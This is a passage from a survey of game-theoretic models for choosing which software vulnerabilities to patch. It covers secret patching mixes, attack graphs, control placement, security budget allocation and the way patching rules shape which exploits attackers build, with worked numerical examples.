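| Fix the worse flaw with probability 0.625 | 7.5 | 3.75 |

Let *p* be the probability that the defender fixes the worse flaw. An attacker who can't see the fix expects to gain 10(1 − *p*) from the worse flaw and 6*p* from the milder one, and will exploit whichever gives more. The defender minimizes the expected loss by making the two equal, which gives *p* = 10/16 = 0.625 and a loss of 3.75. Hiding the fix doesn't help if the defender always fixes the worse flaw, because an attacker who knows this will exploit the milder one, as the first row shows.

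Gianini, Cremonini and colleagues (2015), in *A game theoretic approach to vulnerability patching*, modelled patching as a variant of a search game, in which one player hides something and another looks for it. They assume that attackers also have limited resources and must choose where to spend them. In one of their examples, as described by Jiang, Oo and colleagues (2025) in *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules*, the defender patches one of two vulnerabilities while the attacker simultaneously attacks one. Gianini and colleagues work out the equilibrium odds for the case where no pair of fixed choices is stable. In another of their examples, the players alternate over two rounds and see only part of what the other has done.

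The example with losses of 10 and 6 has no stable pair of fixed choices either. If the defender always fixes the worse flaw, the attacker switches to the milder one. The defender should then fix the milder flaw instead, and the attacker switches back. A stable pair would exist if the fix were weak, for example if it reduced the loss from the worse flaw only from 10 to 7. The attacker would then still attack that flaw, and the defender would always fix it.

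Maghrabi, Pfluegel and colleagues (2017), in *Improved software vulnerability patching techniques using CVSS and game theory*, also look for a Nash equilibrium between an attacker and a defender, with payoffs based on CVSS scores. They built the resulting strategies into a software tool called CAESAIR and suggest that this may give system administrators more accurate defence strategies.

In the payoffs of Sengupta and colleagues, the local PHP flaw from earlier has a CVSS base score of 7.2 and an impact of 10, and the remote one has a base score of 7.5 and an impact of 6.4. A defender with one secret fix should choose the local flaw 49% of the time and the remote flaw 51%, because each is then worth 3.67 to the attacker. The impacts don't affect these odds, because the defender is trying to make the flaws equally attractive to the attacker, who goes by base scores. The defender's expected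 loss is 3.90 if both sides choose simultaneously. It is 3.13 if the attacker knows the odds, because the defender can then adjust them very slightly so that the attacker prefers the remote flaw. If the attacker can see which flaw is fixed, the defender's expected loss is at least 6.4.

For the ten flaws with losses from 10 down to 1, the defender spreads two secret fixes over the six worst.

| Loss from the flaw | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 to 1 |
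|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of fixing it | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0 |

Each of the six is then worth 4.73 to the attacker, and the other four are worth at most 4, so the expected loss is 4.73. Publicly patching the two worst flaws, the best visible choice, gives a loss of 8. Patching at random in secret, but with equal odds for every flaw, also gives an expected loss of 8, so secrecy helps here only if the odds are chosen well.

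Secrecy can also change which flaws are best to fix together. With flaws *a*, *b* and *c*, the best pair to fix is *a* and *b* if attackers can see the choice. If the fixes are secret, the defender should always fix *c* and choose between *a* and *b* with equal probability. The attackers who can use *a* or *b* then fail half the time, and the loss falls from 3 to 2.5.

### How long a fix stays secret

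Patches are hard to keep secret in practice because the update is usually public. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models a software vendor, its users and a hacker, and treats releasing an update as disclosing the vulnerability. In that model, disclosure can be the vendor's best policy only when the hacker could search for unknown flaws with little effort. An organisation that installs the update can hide whether its own systems still have the flaw, but not that the flaw exists.

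Outsiders can often find that out too, because many services announce their version number to anyone who connects. Some Linux distributions add security fixes without changing the main version number, which makes the announcement misleading, but an attacker can try the exploit and see whether it works.

The value of secrecy depends on how often a failed attempt stops the attacker. In the example with losses of 10 and 6, suppose an attacker who fails on one flaw tries the other with probability *s*. The expected loss under the 0.625 mix is then 3.75 × (1 + *s*), while always fixing the worse flaw gives a loss of 6. The secret mix is better only if *s* is below 0.6, which means that a failure has to stop the attacker more than 40% of the time. At *s* = 1 the expected loss is 7.5, the same as if the attacker had seen which flaw was fixed.

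An attacker who scans thousands of addresses an hour loses almost nothing when an exploit fails, so hiding which flaws are patched is pointless. Secrecy is more likely to help where a failed exploit crashes the target or sets off an alarm, or deep inside a network where the attacker can't probe without risking discovery. Even there the benefit fades, because an attacker who learns that a flaw is open can exploit it until the defender fixes it.

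A fix can give useful information to an attacker who can read it. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) reports contests in which one agent attacked software and another repaired it. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code. In one round, a test confirmed that the original exploit no longer worked, but the attacker read the patch and a later test showed a successful attack. After the defender had stopped the original exploit, at least one other exploit succeeded in 92 of 524 test intervals. The rounds were not independent, because they were part of continuing sessions, and the defender wrote its own repairs instead of installing a vendor's tested update. Still, the patching game assumes that a fix removes a flaw completely, and in these contests it usually didn't.

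Security specialists have also long distrusted secrecy because hiding how a system works keeps out people who would help repair it. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) models this argument. Hackers choose between an open system, which costs nothing to examine, and a closed one, which has a cost. Good hackers report the flaws they find, while bad hackers exploit them and generally gain more from finding one.

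Suppose examining the closed system costs 2, and finding a flaw is worth 5 to a good hacker and 20 to a bad one. A good hacker will choose the closed system only if it raises their chance of being first to find a flaw by more than 40 percentage points, while a bad hacker needs an increase of only 10. If the increase is between 10 and 40 points, only bad hackers choose the closed system. Park and Park prove that in equilibrium, a flaw found in a closed system is more likely to have been found by a bad hacker than one found in an open system. If there are enough hackers, and very large rewards are more common among the bad ones, a closed system is also more likely overall to be breached by a bad hacker. The proof assumes that at least some good hackers can examine open systems for free.

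This result has little bearing on whether to hide patches, because an organisation with a private patch list still runs public software that good hackers can examine elsewhere. It applies more directly to an organisation that hides the design of its own custom application or threatens people who test it. A secret mix of patches also doesn't conflict with the principle that Park and Park trace to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should not depend on the enemy's ignorance of the system. The attacker in the calculations above already knows the odds, and only the result of the draw is secret, like the key of a cipher.

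### Several attacker types and secret fixes

The game with secret fixes is a case of a more general one, which Conitzer (2026), in *Open problem*, defines as follows:

- The defender chooses *r* targets to cover.
- An attacker of one of several types attacks one target without seeing which ones the defender chose.
- As in the guarding games of Korzhyk and colleagues, each target has a covered and an uncovered payoff for each side, but the attacker's payoffs depend on their type.

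For patching with a single configuration, the targets are the flaws and *r* is the budget *k*. If the attacker hits an uncovered flaw, the defender loses the flaw's impact score and the attacker gains its base score. Hitting a covered flaw gives both players zero. An attacker type gets a negative payoff for attacking a flaw outside its arsenal, so it never does. One extra target, worth zero to everyone, represents not attacking.

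The defender can choose ten flaws from 287 in about 9 × 10^17 ways, which is far too many to list. *Additive Security Games* (2022) points out that the standard method, which solves one linear program for each attacker option, takes time that grows with the number of defender strategies, so choosing subsets of targets calls for a different approach.

The defender can avoid this by working with each flaw's probability of being fixed, which needs only 287 numbers. A lottery over sets of *k* flaws can produce any such probabilities that add up to *k*. With two fixes, the defender can lay the probabilities end to end along a line two units long, pick a random point in the first unit, and fix the flaw at that point and the flaw one unit further along. Since no probability exceeds 1, the two points always land on different flaws.

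With one attacker type, this makes the problem easy, because the defender can again solve one small linear program for each flaw and take the best result. In *The Mysteries of Security Games*, Xu (2016) shows that finding the equilibrium of a security game is as easy or as hard as the defender's allocation problem, which is to find the most valuable set of targets the defender can cover when each target has a fixed value. If every fix costs the same, the defender only has to sort the flaws by value and take the top *k*. If the costs differ, the allocation problem is the knapsack problem from the previous section.

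The problem is much harder with several attacker types. Li, Conitzer and Korzhyk (2016) proved in *Catcher-Evader Games* that finding the best mix to commit to is strongly NP-hard, even when each type attacks only one target. "Strongly" means that the problem stays hard even when all the numbers involved are small, which rules out the methods that solve moderate knapsack problems quickly.

Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a security game. The puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to *N* variables satisfies all of *M* conditions, such as "*x* is true or *y* is false". The game has one target for each variable and one for its negation, as well as a bonus target and a punishment target. The defender can cover *N* targets, and covering a target amounts to declaring that statement false. Three groups of attacker types, all equally likely, enforce the rules:

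- For each of the 2*N* statements, one type attacks the bonus target if the defender is certain to cover that statement, which gives the defender 1. Otherwise it attacks the statement, which gives the defender 0.
- For each variable, one type attacks the punishment target if the defender sometimes covers the variable and sometimes or always covers its negation as well. This is infinitely bad for the defender.
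- For each condition, one type attacks the punishment target if the defender ever covers each of the statements that could satisfy it.

The defender can reach an expected payoff of *N*/(3*N* + *M*) only if the puzzle has a solution, so a fast way to find the best mix would also solve the puzzle.

The problem becomes hard as the number of attacker types grows. With only three types, as in the web application, a computer can solve a linear program for every combination of their replies.

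The proof assumes that the attacker knows the defender's odds, which may not be true for patching. An attacker can estimate the odds for a website that switches configurations many times, but a defender usually draws a set of patches only once. The attacker then can't learn the odds unless the defender publishes them or uses the same policy at hundreds of branches. Li and colleagues suggest that a Nash equilibrium may be the better model when the attacker can't learn the odds. With one attacker type, the choice of model doesn't affect what the defender should do. A defender who can fix a set of flaws can also fix any subset of it, so the condition of Korzhyk and colleagues holds, and the best mix to commit to is also a Nash strategy. With several types, the two strategies generally differ.

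In a game with attacker types, a Nash equilibrium is called a Bayes-Nash equilibrium. Every type's attack is a best response to the defender's odds, and those odds are a best response to the average of all the types' attacks. Li and colleagues' algorithm for finding one starts with a defender who can't cover anything, so each type attacks its favourite target. It then increases the defender's coverage a little at a time, keeping both sides at best responses. When it gets stuck, it uses standard network-flow methods to move attacks between targets that the attackers find equally good. In tests on random games with as many types as targets, the number of rounds grew roughly in proportion to the size of the game, but the limit they could prove is exponential.

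Conitzer asked again in October 2026, in a note originally written for a research programme in 2015, whether any algorithm can always find such an equilibrium in polynomial time. For ordinary two-player games written out as a table, the best commitment is easy to compute and researchers believe that a Nash equilibrium is hard, but this order of difficulty seems to be reversed here.

A game may have several Nash equilibria, and a defender who plays a strategy from one may do badly against an attacker playing a strategy from another. Li and colleagues gave a proof that this can't happen in their games, because any defender strategy from one equilibrium also forms an equilibrium with the attackers' strategies from another. Conitzer writes more cautiously that strategies appear to be interchangeable in this way in generic games, those without exact coincidences among the payoffs, and cites a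 2026 manuscript by the AI model ChatGPT-6 Astra. Nobody appears to have published an answer to the main question by early December 2026.

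## Attacks that chain vulnerabilities, and budgets shared with other defences

In the games so far, an attacker needs only one flaw. But CVE-2014-0185, the PHP flaw in both published critical sets, helps only someone who already has an account on the server. An intruder on the internet has to use another flaw first, so patching that flaw would stop them too.

### Attack graphs

An attack graph maps these sequences. Each node is a state the attacker can reach, such as control of a web server, and each arrow is an attack step from one state to another. *Minimizing expected maximum risk from cyber attacks* (2016) uses this definition to study which steps to block on a limited budget.

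An invented company network has six nodes: the internet, a web server, a mail server, a file server, a laptop and a database. Five flaws connect them.

| Flaw | Leads from | Leads to | CVSS score | Chance that the step works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | internet | mail server | 10.0 | 0.9 |
| W | internet | web server | 7.5 | 0.9 |
| L | laptop | file server | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| F | web server | file server | 6.5 | 0.8 |
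| D | file server | database | 4.1 | 0.5 |

The company loses 10 if someone copies the database and 3 if someone reads the mail. An attacker can't reach anything else from the mail server. The attacker knows all five flaws and is either an outsider, who starts on the internet (probability 0.6), or an insider, who starts on the laptop (probability 0.4). Each type makes one attempt, along the path with the highest expected damage.

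The outsider reaches the database with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36, for an expected loss of 3.6. The expected loss from the mail server would be only 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. The insider reaches the database with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, for an expected loss of 4.

| Fixed | Loss from the outsider | Loss from the insider | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.6 | 4 | 3.76 |
| M | 3.6 | 4 | 3.76 |
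| W or F | 2.7 | 4 | 3.22 |
| L | 3.6 | 0 | 2.16 |
| D | 2.7 | 0 | 1.62 |
| M and W | 0 | 4 | 1.60 |
| M and D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A defender who can patch only one vulnerability should choose D because every path to the database uses it, even though it has the lowest score of the five. Patching only M, which has the highest possible score, achieves nothing. A defender who ranks by CVSS has to patch both M and W to get about the same result as patching D alone.

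With two fixes, the best pair is M and D. M becomes worth patching once D is patched, because the outsider can then no longer reach the database and attacks the mail server instead. Every other pair leaves a loss of at least 1.60.

Two flaws on the same path are substitutes. Fixing both W and F leaves a loss of 3.22, the same as fixing either one alone. Flaws on alternative routes to the same place are like *a* and *b* in the earlier example, where fixing one did not help until the defender had fixed the other.

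The NVD's records describe each flaw and its severity, but not which machines in a particular company can reach each other. To build this graph, a team has to add that information and estimate the chance that each step of an attack works.

### Choosing controls along the paths

A firewall rule, a stricter login or staff training can make an attack step less likely to work without patching the flaw. In *Dealing with uncertainty in cybersecurity decision support*, Zhang and Malacaria (2025) point out that an organisation can't remove a router just because it may have a vulnerability, so their model gives each control a multiplier for the attacker's chance of success at a step. A multiplier of 0.4 cuts that chance to 40% of what it was, and the multipliers of several controls on one step multiply together. Each control has a direct cost in money and an indirect cost in disruption, and each type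 of cost has its own budget.

They illustrate this with a four-node graph. An attacker outside the network can attack a database directly, or go through a router, a workstation or both. Four controls cost 1 each, the budget is 2, and the multipliers are 0.4, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The best pair has multipliers of 0.4 and 0.2, and leaves the attacker a 40% chance of success. It excludes the strongest control, with a multiplier of 0.1, because every pair that includes that control leaves some path completely unprotected.

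The difficulty is that the defender minimises a number that the attacker then maximises, and a large graph has far too many paths to list. Khouzani, Liu and Malacaria (2019), in *Scalable min-max multi-objective cyber-security optimisation over probabilistic attack graphs*, provided the solution that the later papers build on. It turns the two levels into a single minimisation in four steps:

1. Take logarithms. The chance that a path works is a product, so its logarithm is a sum. Choosing a control adds the logarithm of its multiplier to each step it protects, which makes the defender's choices linear.
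2. Describe the attacker's path with a yes-or-no unknown for each arrow, and require the attacker to leave every intermediate node as often as they enter it.
3. Let those unknowns take fractional values. The conditions have a structure, called total unimodularity, which guarantees that some best solution still uses whole numbers. The attacker's problem is now an ordinary linear program.
4. Replace the attacker's maximisation with its dual, a minimisation that always has the same optimum.

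The dual has a simple meaning. It gives every node a value, which is an upper limit on the attacker's chance of reaching the target from there. Without the logarithms, each arrow imposes the condition

value of the node it leaves ≥ chance that the step works × value of the node it enters.

In the six-node example, the database has a value of 1. The smallest values that satisfy the conditions are 0.5 for the file server, 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for the web server and 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 for the internet, which is the outsider's chance of reaching the database. The defender can choose the controls and the node values together in one mixed-integer program, without listing any paths. Solving this program took less than four minutes on a random graph with 20,000 nodes, about 50,000 arrows and 37 controls.

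In their 2025 experiments, Zhang and Malacaria compared optimised choices of controls with random ones. They generated 20 random graphs of each size and gave the defender 70% of the cost of all the controls. The optimised defender planned with the midpoint of each control's range of possible multipliers, and the true values were then drawn at random. A "greedy" defender bought the most effective controls without considering their position in the graph. The table gives the attacker's average chance of success.

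| Graph | Optimised | Greedy | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 nodes, 3 layers | 22% | 65% | 65% |
| 50 nodes, 5 layers | 7% | 42% | 30% |
| 100 nodes, 5 layers | 15% | 50% | 66% |
| 100 nodes, 10 layers | 2% | 11% | 17% |

Random selection leaves the attacker roughly three to eight times as likely to succeed, even when the budget covers most of the controls, because the attacker needs only one unprotected path. The graphs and multipliers are artificial, so the ratios show how much placement can matter in the model, not how much a real company would gain.

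### When the intruder is already inside

A plan made before an attack can become outdated during it. In the six-node example, patching W is worth 0.54 before the attack but nothing once an intruder controls the web server.

Zhang and Malacaria (2021), in *Bayesian Stackelberg games for cyber-security decision support*, therefore optimise twice. The first optimisation chooses the best portfolio of controls for the whole graph. If an attack may be under way, a learning component estimates how likely each possible attack is, and the second optimisation chooses a portfolio to counter it. This second step is a Bayesian Stackelberg game in which an attacker's type is their position in the network. The defender commits to the controls, and each type of attacker then takes the best path that remains from their position.

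The defender now wants to minimise an average,

sum over positions *t* of *P*(*t*) × (chance of success from *t*),

and the logarithm trick no longer makes everything linear, because the logarithm of a sum is not a sum of logarithms. The program has to work with the chances themselves, which are exponentials of its node values. Exponentials curve in a way that suits a minimisation, so Zhang and Malacaria could use mixed-integer conic programming, which extends linear programming to certain curved conditions.

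They report that their method is more efficient than more recent solvers and the older approach of merging all the types into one artificial attacker. They also report significant security improvements over previous ways of responding to ongoing attacks. In 2025, however, they wrote that minimising an average in this way doesn't scale to the graphs in their newer paper, which have up to 1,000 nodes. In that paper they instead minimise the product of the risks, which stays linear after taking logarithms.

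A defender can also learn during an attack by updating the odds of each attacker type at every stage. Shen, He and Zhang's *Simulation-Informed Bayesian Stackelberg Defense for Multi-Stage Cyber Attacks* divides an attack on a simulated ten-node network into five stages. A simulation predicts what each type would do at each stage, and the defender gives more weight to an observation when the prediction is more confident.

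### The worst attack against the working day

All these methods need probabilities for the attacker's type or position. In *Pareto-optimal adversarial defense of enterprise systems* (2015), Serra, Jajodia and colleagues plan for the worst attack instead. They observe that most security managers patch the most dangerous flaws, which leaves an adversary free to get in through less important ones, as with flaw D. They connect the flaws in an enterprise in a "vulnerability dependency graph" and use an integer linear program to find the set of flaws that gives the attacker the greatest expected impact.

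The attacker chooses a set of flaws, so they can cause damage in several places. If the outsider in the six-node example attacks both the mail server and the database, the expected loss from this attacker rises from 3.6 to 6.3. Fixing M alone now lowers the total expected loss by 1.62, whereas before it had no benefit. Planning for the worst attack also removes the risk that a fix does harm.

The defender also has to keep the company working. Installing a patch can interrupt a service, and switching a product off stops the attack but also stops people from using the product. Serra and colleagues look for a Pareto-optimal plan, meaning one that no other plan beats on one measure without doing worse on another. Suppose that patching D loses 2% of a day's work and switching off the file server loses 30%. Either one blocks every path to the database, so the defender should patch D if a patch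 is available. If there is no patch, whether to switch off the server depends on how much lost work the company will accept, which the graph doesn't show.

Serra and colleagues report acceptable running times on graphs with 30,000 edges. In 2018, a related team of Chakraborty, Jajodia and colleagues added honeypots. They argue that a defender can't place honeypots and ordinary defences independently, and they prove that finding the best joint placement is NP-hard. In their experiments on real and simulated networks, a greedy method came close to the best placement, although choosing fixes greedily can fail badly in the patching game.

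### Games beside plain budgeting

Patching usually competes for money with firewalls, training and monitoring. It also competes for staff time, which *Game Theory Meets Information Security Management*, by Fielder, Panaousis and colleagues, divides among targets. In the paper's example, an unattended spam filter stops 60% of junk mail, and one that an administrator monitors and upgrades stops 90%.

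Their later paper, *Decision support approaches for cyber security investment* (Fielder, Panaousis and colleagues, 2016), compares three ways of spending a small firm's security budget. The attacker buys ready-made tools and picks a target without seeing the defences. The defender decides how thoroughly to apply each control. A mixed strategy here can describe how controls are divided among machines. For example, 30% real-time scanning and 70% regular scanning means that the most important 30% of devices get real-time scanning and the rest get regular scanning.

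- The full game treats every affordable combination of controls as one option and finds the best mix of them.
- The pure knapsack picks one level for each control, to protect the weakest target as well as the budget allows.
- The hybrid solves a small game for each control separately, then uses a knapsack to choose among the resulting plans.

In a small case with seven controls and 13 vulnerabilities, the full game generally protected the weakest target best when the budget was low, because it could combine controls more flexibly. The hybrid occasionally beat the knapsack. As the budget grew, all three methods led to similar levels of damage. The game is therefore most useful to firms with small budgets, but Fielder and colleagues worry that its plans are so complicated that staff might carry them out wrongly.

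The full game also quickly becomes unmanageable. A more realistic case with 27 controls and 36 attacks has around 10^15 defender options, so the researchers used the hybrid, with a search method that doesn't guarantee the best answer. The resulting plans included patch management at every budget. On a scale where weekly patching costs 1, the plan for a budget of 3 combined moderate patching with firewalls, anti-malware software and secure configuration. The plan for a budget of 8 included the highest level of patching, which means checking for patches daily and installing them as soon as possible.

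This supports giving patching a large share of a small budget, but it doesn't help a team decide which flaws to patch. The match with the UK government's Cyber Essentials guidance, which Fielder and colleagues see as validation, is weak evidence because the model's controls also come from a list of expert recommendations and the comparison uses no data on actual breaches. Their printed knapsack formula also adds up the effects of controls, so two that each stop 60% of attacks would together stop 120% unless the inputs prevent it. Zhang and Malacaria instead multiply the chances that an attack gets past each control, so the two would together stop 84%.

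### Spending the budget on finding flaws

A team can also spend a limited budget on looking for unknown flaws. *VCAO* (Mishra, 2026) applies the game to AI agents that search the Linux kernel. Its attack graph runs from entry points to the kernel, such as the calls that ordinary programs make, through internal functions and privilege boundaries to goals such as full control of the machine. The three attacker types are an advanced group, an opportunist and an insider. A program derived from DOBSS divides the search budget among parts of the code. The agents then run their tools, the results update the estimated chance of a flaw in each part, and the program divides the remaining budget again.

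Mishra tested this on 847 known CVEs from 2019 to 2025 by running the search on older kernel versions that still contained them. The yield in the table is the total CVSS score of confirmed findings per unit of budget.

| Method | Yield | Hours to first finding | False alarms among findings sent to people | Modelled cut in attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal budget for every file | 0.31 | 14.2 | 42.7% | 18.3% |
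| Most frequently changed files first | 0.39 | 11.8 | 38.2% | 22.1% |
| Fuzzing only (running code on generated inputs) | 0.42 | 8.4 | 31.4% | 26.7% |
| Static analysis only (checking code without running it) | 0.59 | 9.7 | 47.3% | 31.2% |
| AI agents without the game | 0.81 | 5.1 | 24.6% | 48.5% |
| VCAO without a search for similar flaws | 1.02 | 3.8 | 15.3% | 61.7% |
| Full VCAO | 1.13 | 3.2 | 15.1% | 67.8% |

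The full system has 2.7 times the yield of fuzzing alone and 1.4 times that of AI agents without the game. When Mishra replaced only the game with a standard rule for balancing exploration against known rewards, the yield fell by 21%, from 1.13 to 0.89. Most of the improvement over an equal budget therefore comes from other parts of the system. VCAO's advertised 68% cut in false alarms is relative to static analysis, the worst method. Relative to the agents without the game, the cut is 39%.

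Mishra describes a live mode on recent kernels, but the result tables cover only the replay of old CVEs, so none of these figures measures the discovery of new flaws. The language model may have seen some of those CVEs in training, which would give every method that uses one an unfair advantage over those that don't. The last column, the attacker's loss, is purely a calculation on the same kind of graph that VCAO uses to plan, so it favours VCAO.

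Another problem is that the attacker's payoff formula adds a reward for every function along a path, so a longer path can look more attractive to the attacker. But every step in a chain has to work, and Mishra's own formula for reaching a goal multiplies the chances, which makes long paths less likely to succeed.

VCAO's search loop also removes a confirmed flaw's arrows from the graph as if someone had already fixed it. If a firm already can't keep up with its patches, finding flaws faster mostly lengthens the list it has to choose from.

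## When the patching rule changes which exploits attackers build

In the model of Sengupta and colleagues, attackers start with a working exploit for every flaw in their arsenal. In practice, someone has to write or buy each exploit, and nobody will do so if it costs more than it earns. This cost can change which flaw the defender should fix.

In the earlier example, half of the attackers can use flaw *a* or flaw *b*, either of which causes the defender a loss of 10, and the other half can use only flaw *c*, which causes a loss of 6. Suppose the attackers gain what the defender loses, and already have exploits for *a* and *c* but not for *b*. If an exploit for *b* costs 12 to write, the first group won't write one, so patching *a* cuts the expected loss from 8 to 3, while patching *c* cuts it only to 5. If the exploit costs 4, the first group writes it once *a* is patched and the loss stays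 at 8, so patching *c* is better again. In this example, ranking flaws by severity picks the better patch only when the exploit for *b* is too expensive to be worth writing.

### The work-averse attacker

*The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) uses the cost of exploits to explain why attackers on the web used only about 100 of the 50,000 flaws in public databases. It covers mass attackers, who target many machines of possibly low value, and leaves out specialised groups that pick a few valuable targets.

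Their attacker already has one exploit and is deciding whether to add another. The old exploit works on fewer machines each day, because owners patch at a rate λ. If *N* is the number of machines and θ the share that had the flaw at the start, then *N* × θ × e^(−λ*t*) are still open after *t* days. A new exploit has a one-off cost *C*. Keeping it going costs almost nothing, since software can disguise malware from virus scanners within minutes. It earns extra money only on machines that the old exploit couldn't reach, so it is worth

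(daily revenue per machine × newly reachable machines) / (λ + δ) − *C*,

where δ is the rate at which the attacker discounts future income. Suppose a new exploit reaches 10,000 more machines, each worth $0.10 a day, and λ and δ are both 1% a day. The revenue is worth $1,000 / 0.02 = $50,000. An exploit that costs $40,000 is worth writing and one that costs $80,000 is not. A second exploit for the same version of the same software reaches no new machines, so it is worth nothing at any price.

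In this formula the value of the new exploit doesn't depend on when the attacker writes it, because in the model, patching of the newly reachable machines starts only when the attack begins. An attacker who simply maximised profit would therefore write the exploit immediately or never. Allodi and colleagues get a finite delay by adding a condition that ties the marginal profit to the revenue from a single machine. Their prediction that new exploits come more than 100 days apart depends on this condition, but their prediction of one exploit per software version doesn't.

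They tested the predictions on attacks that Symantec's security software recorded on more than a million machines over up to three years. They paired successive attacks on similar machines, which gave 2.3 million rows, and compared the flaws that the two attacks used.

| The later attack used | Predicted frequency |
|---|---|
| the same flaw | most common |
| a different flaw in another version of the same software | less common |
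| a different flaw in the same version | rarest |

Repeated use of the same flaw was the most common kind of attack in every category of software. The full predicted order held for plug-ins. For server software, the two kinds of attack on different flaws were too close to rank. For Internet Explorer, those two appeared in the reverse of the predicted order, which Allodi and colleagues traced to one pair of flaws in version 7. The exploit for one was essentially the exploit for the other with the variables renamed, so it took almost no effort to write. Without that pair, the predicted order returned. They arrived at this explanation after seeing the result, but it fits the theory well.

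Attackers were also slow to switch to new exploits. It took about 800 days before a later attack was more likely to use a new flaw than the old one. About 20% of attacks 1,000 days apart still used the same exploit.

The statistical model behind these findings explains only roughly 10% of the variation in the number of attacked machines, and with 2.3 million rows almost any effect is statistically significant. Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that a shortage of skilled exploit writers or difficulty finding suppliers for the parts of an attack could produce the same pattern. They extracted the data in 2013, when people wrote exploits by hand.

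They conclude that if mass attackers use only one flaw per version, defenders who can't update their software can remove most of the risk by filtering out attacks on that flaw, and can deal with the other flaws later. This is reasonable advice for one organisation, but if most organisations followed it, the exploit would stop earning money and attackers would have a reason to write a new one.

### A rule that many defenders follow

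Jiang and colleagues simulate this feedback with many organisations that follow a public patching rule and a single attacker who studies the rule before deciding which exploits to build. The game has eight periods and eight flaws. Each flaw becomes public in one of the first four periods and starts with 20 to 100 unpatched copies, where a copy is one flaw on one machine. The defenders lose 1 per period for each exploited copy on a machine that faces the internet and 0.25 for each one on a machine that doesn't. These losses double if an attacker can automate the exploit.

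Each period has three steps:

1. Every exploit that the attacker has finished does damage on all unpatched copies.
2. A public catalog, modelled on CISA's KEV catalog, adds the flaws whose exploitation began two periods earlier. It leaves out flaws that have no remedy, about a fifth of the total.
3. Defenders repair 5% of the remaining copies of every published flaw as routine. They then spend a patching budget, equal to 5% of all the copies in the game, according to their rule.

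The rules differ only in how they spend that budget.

| Rule | How defenders spend the budget |
|---|---|
| Score-first | On published flaws in order of a score that estimates the damage per copy |
| Listed-first | On all listed flaws in proportion to their remaining copies, then on the rest by score |
| Listed-then-score | On listed flaws in order of score, then on the rest by score |
| Status quo | 80% as in listed-first and 20% by score |

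The attacker chooses a development plan, which is a set of flaws to build exploits for. With eight flaws, there are 256 possible plans. The attacker's payoff is the damage done minus the cost of the exploits. The attacker usually picks one of the better plans. In the main tests, every exploit is ready as soon as its flaw becomes public.

Security researchers commonly compare patching rules by running them against a record of past attacks. Jiang and colleagues call this fixed-response replay, because the attacks stay the same whichever rule they test. Their alternative, policy-specific evaluation, works out afresh what the attacker would build against each rule. Write *P*(*S* | *r*) for the probability that the attacker picks plan *S* when responding to rule *r*. Then

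replay loss of a rule = sum over all *S* of *P*(*S* | status quo) × (loss from *S* under the rule)

policy-specific loss of a rule = sum over all *S* of *P*(*S* | the rule) × (loss from *S* under the rule).

### An example with two flaws

Jiang and colleagues include a small example that readers can check by hand. Flaw A has 40 copies, each costing 2 per period, and has no remedy, so it never enters the catalog. Flaw B has 100 copies, each costing 1 per period, and can enter the catalog. Both become public at the start, and the attacker always picks the best plan. The budget is 5% of the 140 copies, or 7 copies per period.

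Under score-first, the budget goes to A because each unpatched copy of A does more damage than one of B. The number of unpatched copies of A falls from 40 to 31, 22.5, 14.3, 6.6 and zero. The damage from A is twice the sum of those numbers, or 228.8. Under listed-first, if the attacker exploits both flaws, B enters the catalog in the third period and takes the whole budget from then on. A still has 17.4 unpatched copies in the last period, and the damage from A is 379.9.

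| Rule | Damage if the attacker exploits only B | Extra damage from exploiting A too |
|---|---|---|
| Score-first | 650.5 | 228.8 |
| Status quo | 594.6 | 340.6 |
| Listed-first | 574.9 | 379.9 |

Suppose each exploit costs 360 to build. Under the status quo, an exploit for A would earn 340.6, so the attacker builds only the exploit for B. Replay holds that choice fixed and compares the rules on B alone, which gives a loss of 574.9 under listed-first and 650.5 under score-first. But an attacker who knows that defenders use listed-first can earn 379.9 from A, so they build both exploits and the loss rises to 954.8. Under score-first, the attacker still builds only the exploit for B, and the loss stays at 650.5. Score-first is therefore better by 304.3, although it was worse by 75.6 in the replay comparison.

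The next table gives the outcome for every possible cost, converted from the paper's relative scale into units of damage.

| Cost of each exploit | Built against status quo | Built against listed-first | Built against score-first | Better rule in replay | Better rule when the attacker responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 229 | A and B | A and B | A and B | score-first by 76 | score-first by 76 |
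| 229 to 341 | A and B | A and B | B | score-first by 76 | score-first by 304 |
| 341 to 380 | B | A and B | B | listed-first by 76 | score-first by 304 |
| 380 to 575 | B | B | B | listed-first by 76 | listed-first by 76 |
| 575 to 595 | B | nothing | B | listed-first by 76 | listed-first by 651 |
| 595 to 651 | nothing | nothing | B | no difference | listed-first by 651 |
| Above 651 | nothing | nothing | nothing | no difference | no difference |

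Replay leads to the wrong choice of rule only in a narrow range of exploit costs. More often, it identifies the better rule but misestimates its advantage. When exploits cost between 575 and 651, listed-first deters the attacker completely, because the defenders will patch B too quickly for an exploit to be profitable. Replay can't measure this benefit, because a record of past attacks doesn't show which attacks a rule would have deterred.

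The example depends on an odd feature of the model. Defenders who follow the score-first rule repair flaw A even though it has no remedy. In the model, lacking a remedy keeps a flaw out of the catalog but doesn't prevent its repair. In practice, repairing such a flaw would have to mean something like switching the software off.

### Replay against a responding attacker

For the main comparison, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,600 random games and chose their tests before running them. The score correctly ordered pairs of flaws with unequal damage 70% of the time. Exploit costs are on a relative scale, where 1 is roughly the cost at which a perfectly calculating attacker facing the status quo would build exploits for a tenth of the flaws.

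| Relative cost of an exploit | Better rule in replay | Better rule when the attacker responds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.177 | score-first by 36.7 | score-first by 82.8 |
| 0.595 | listed-first by 23.3 | score-first by 36.0 |
| 1.000 | listed-first by 47.2 | listed-first by 82.1 |

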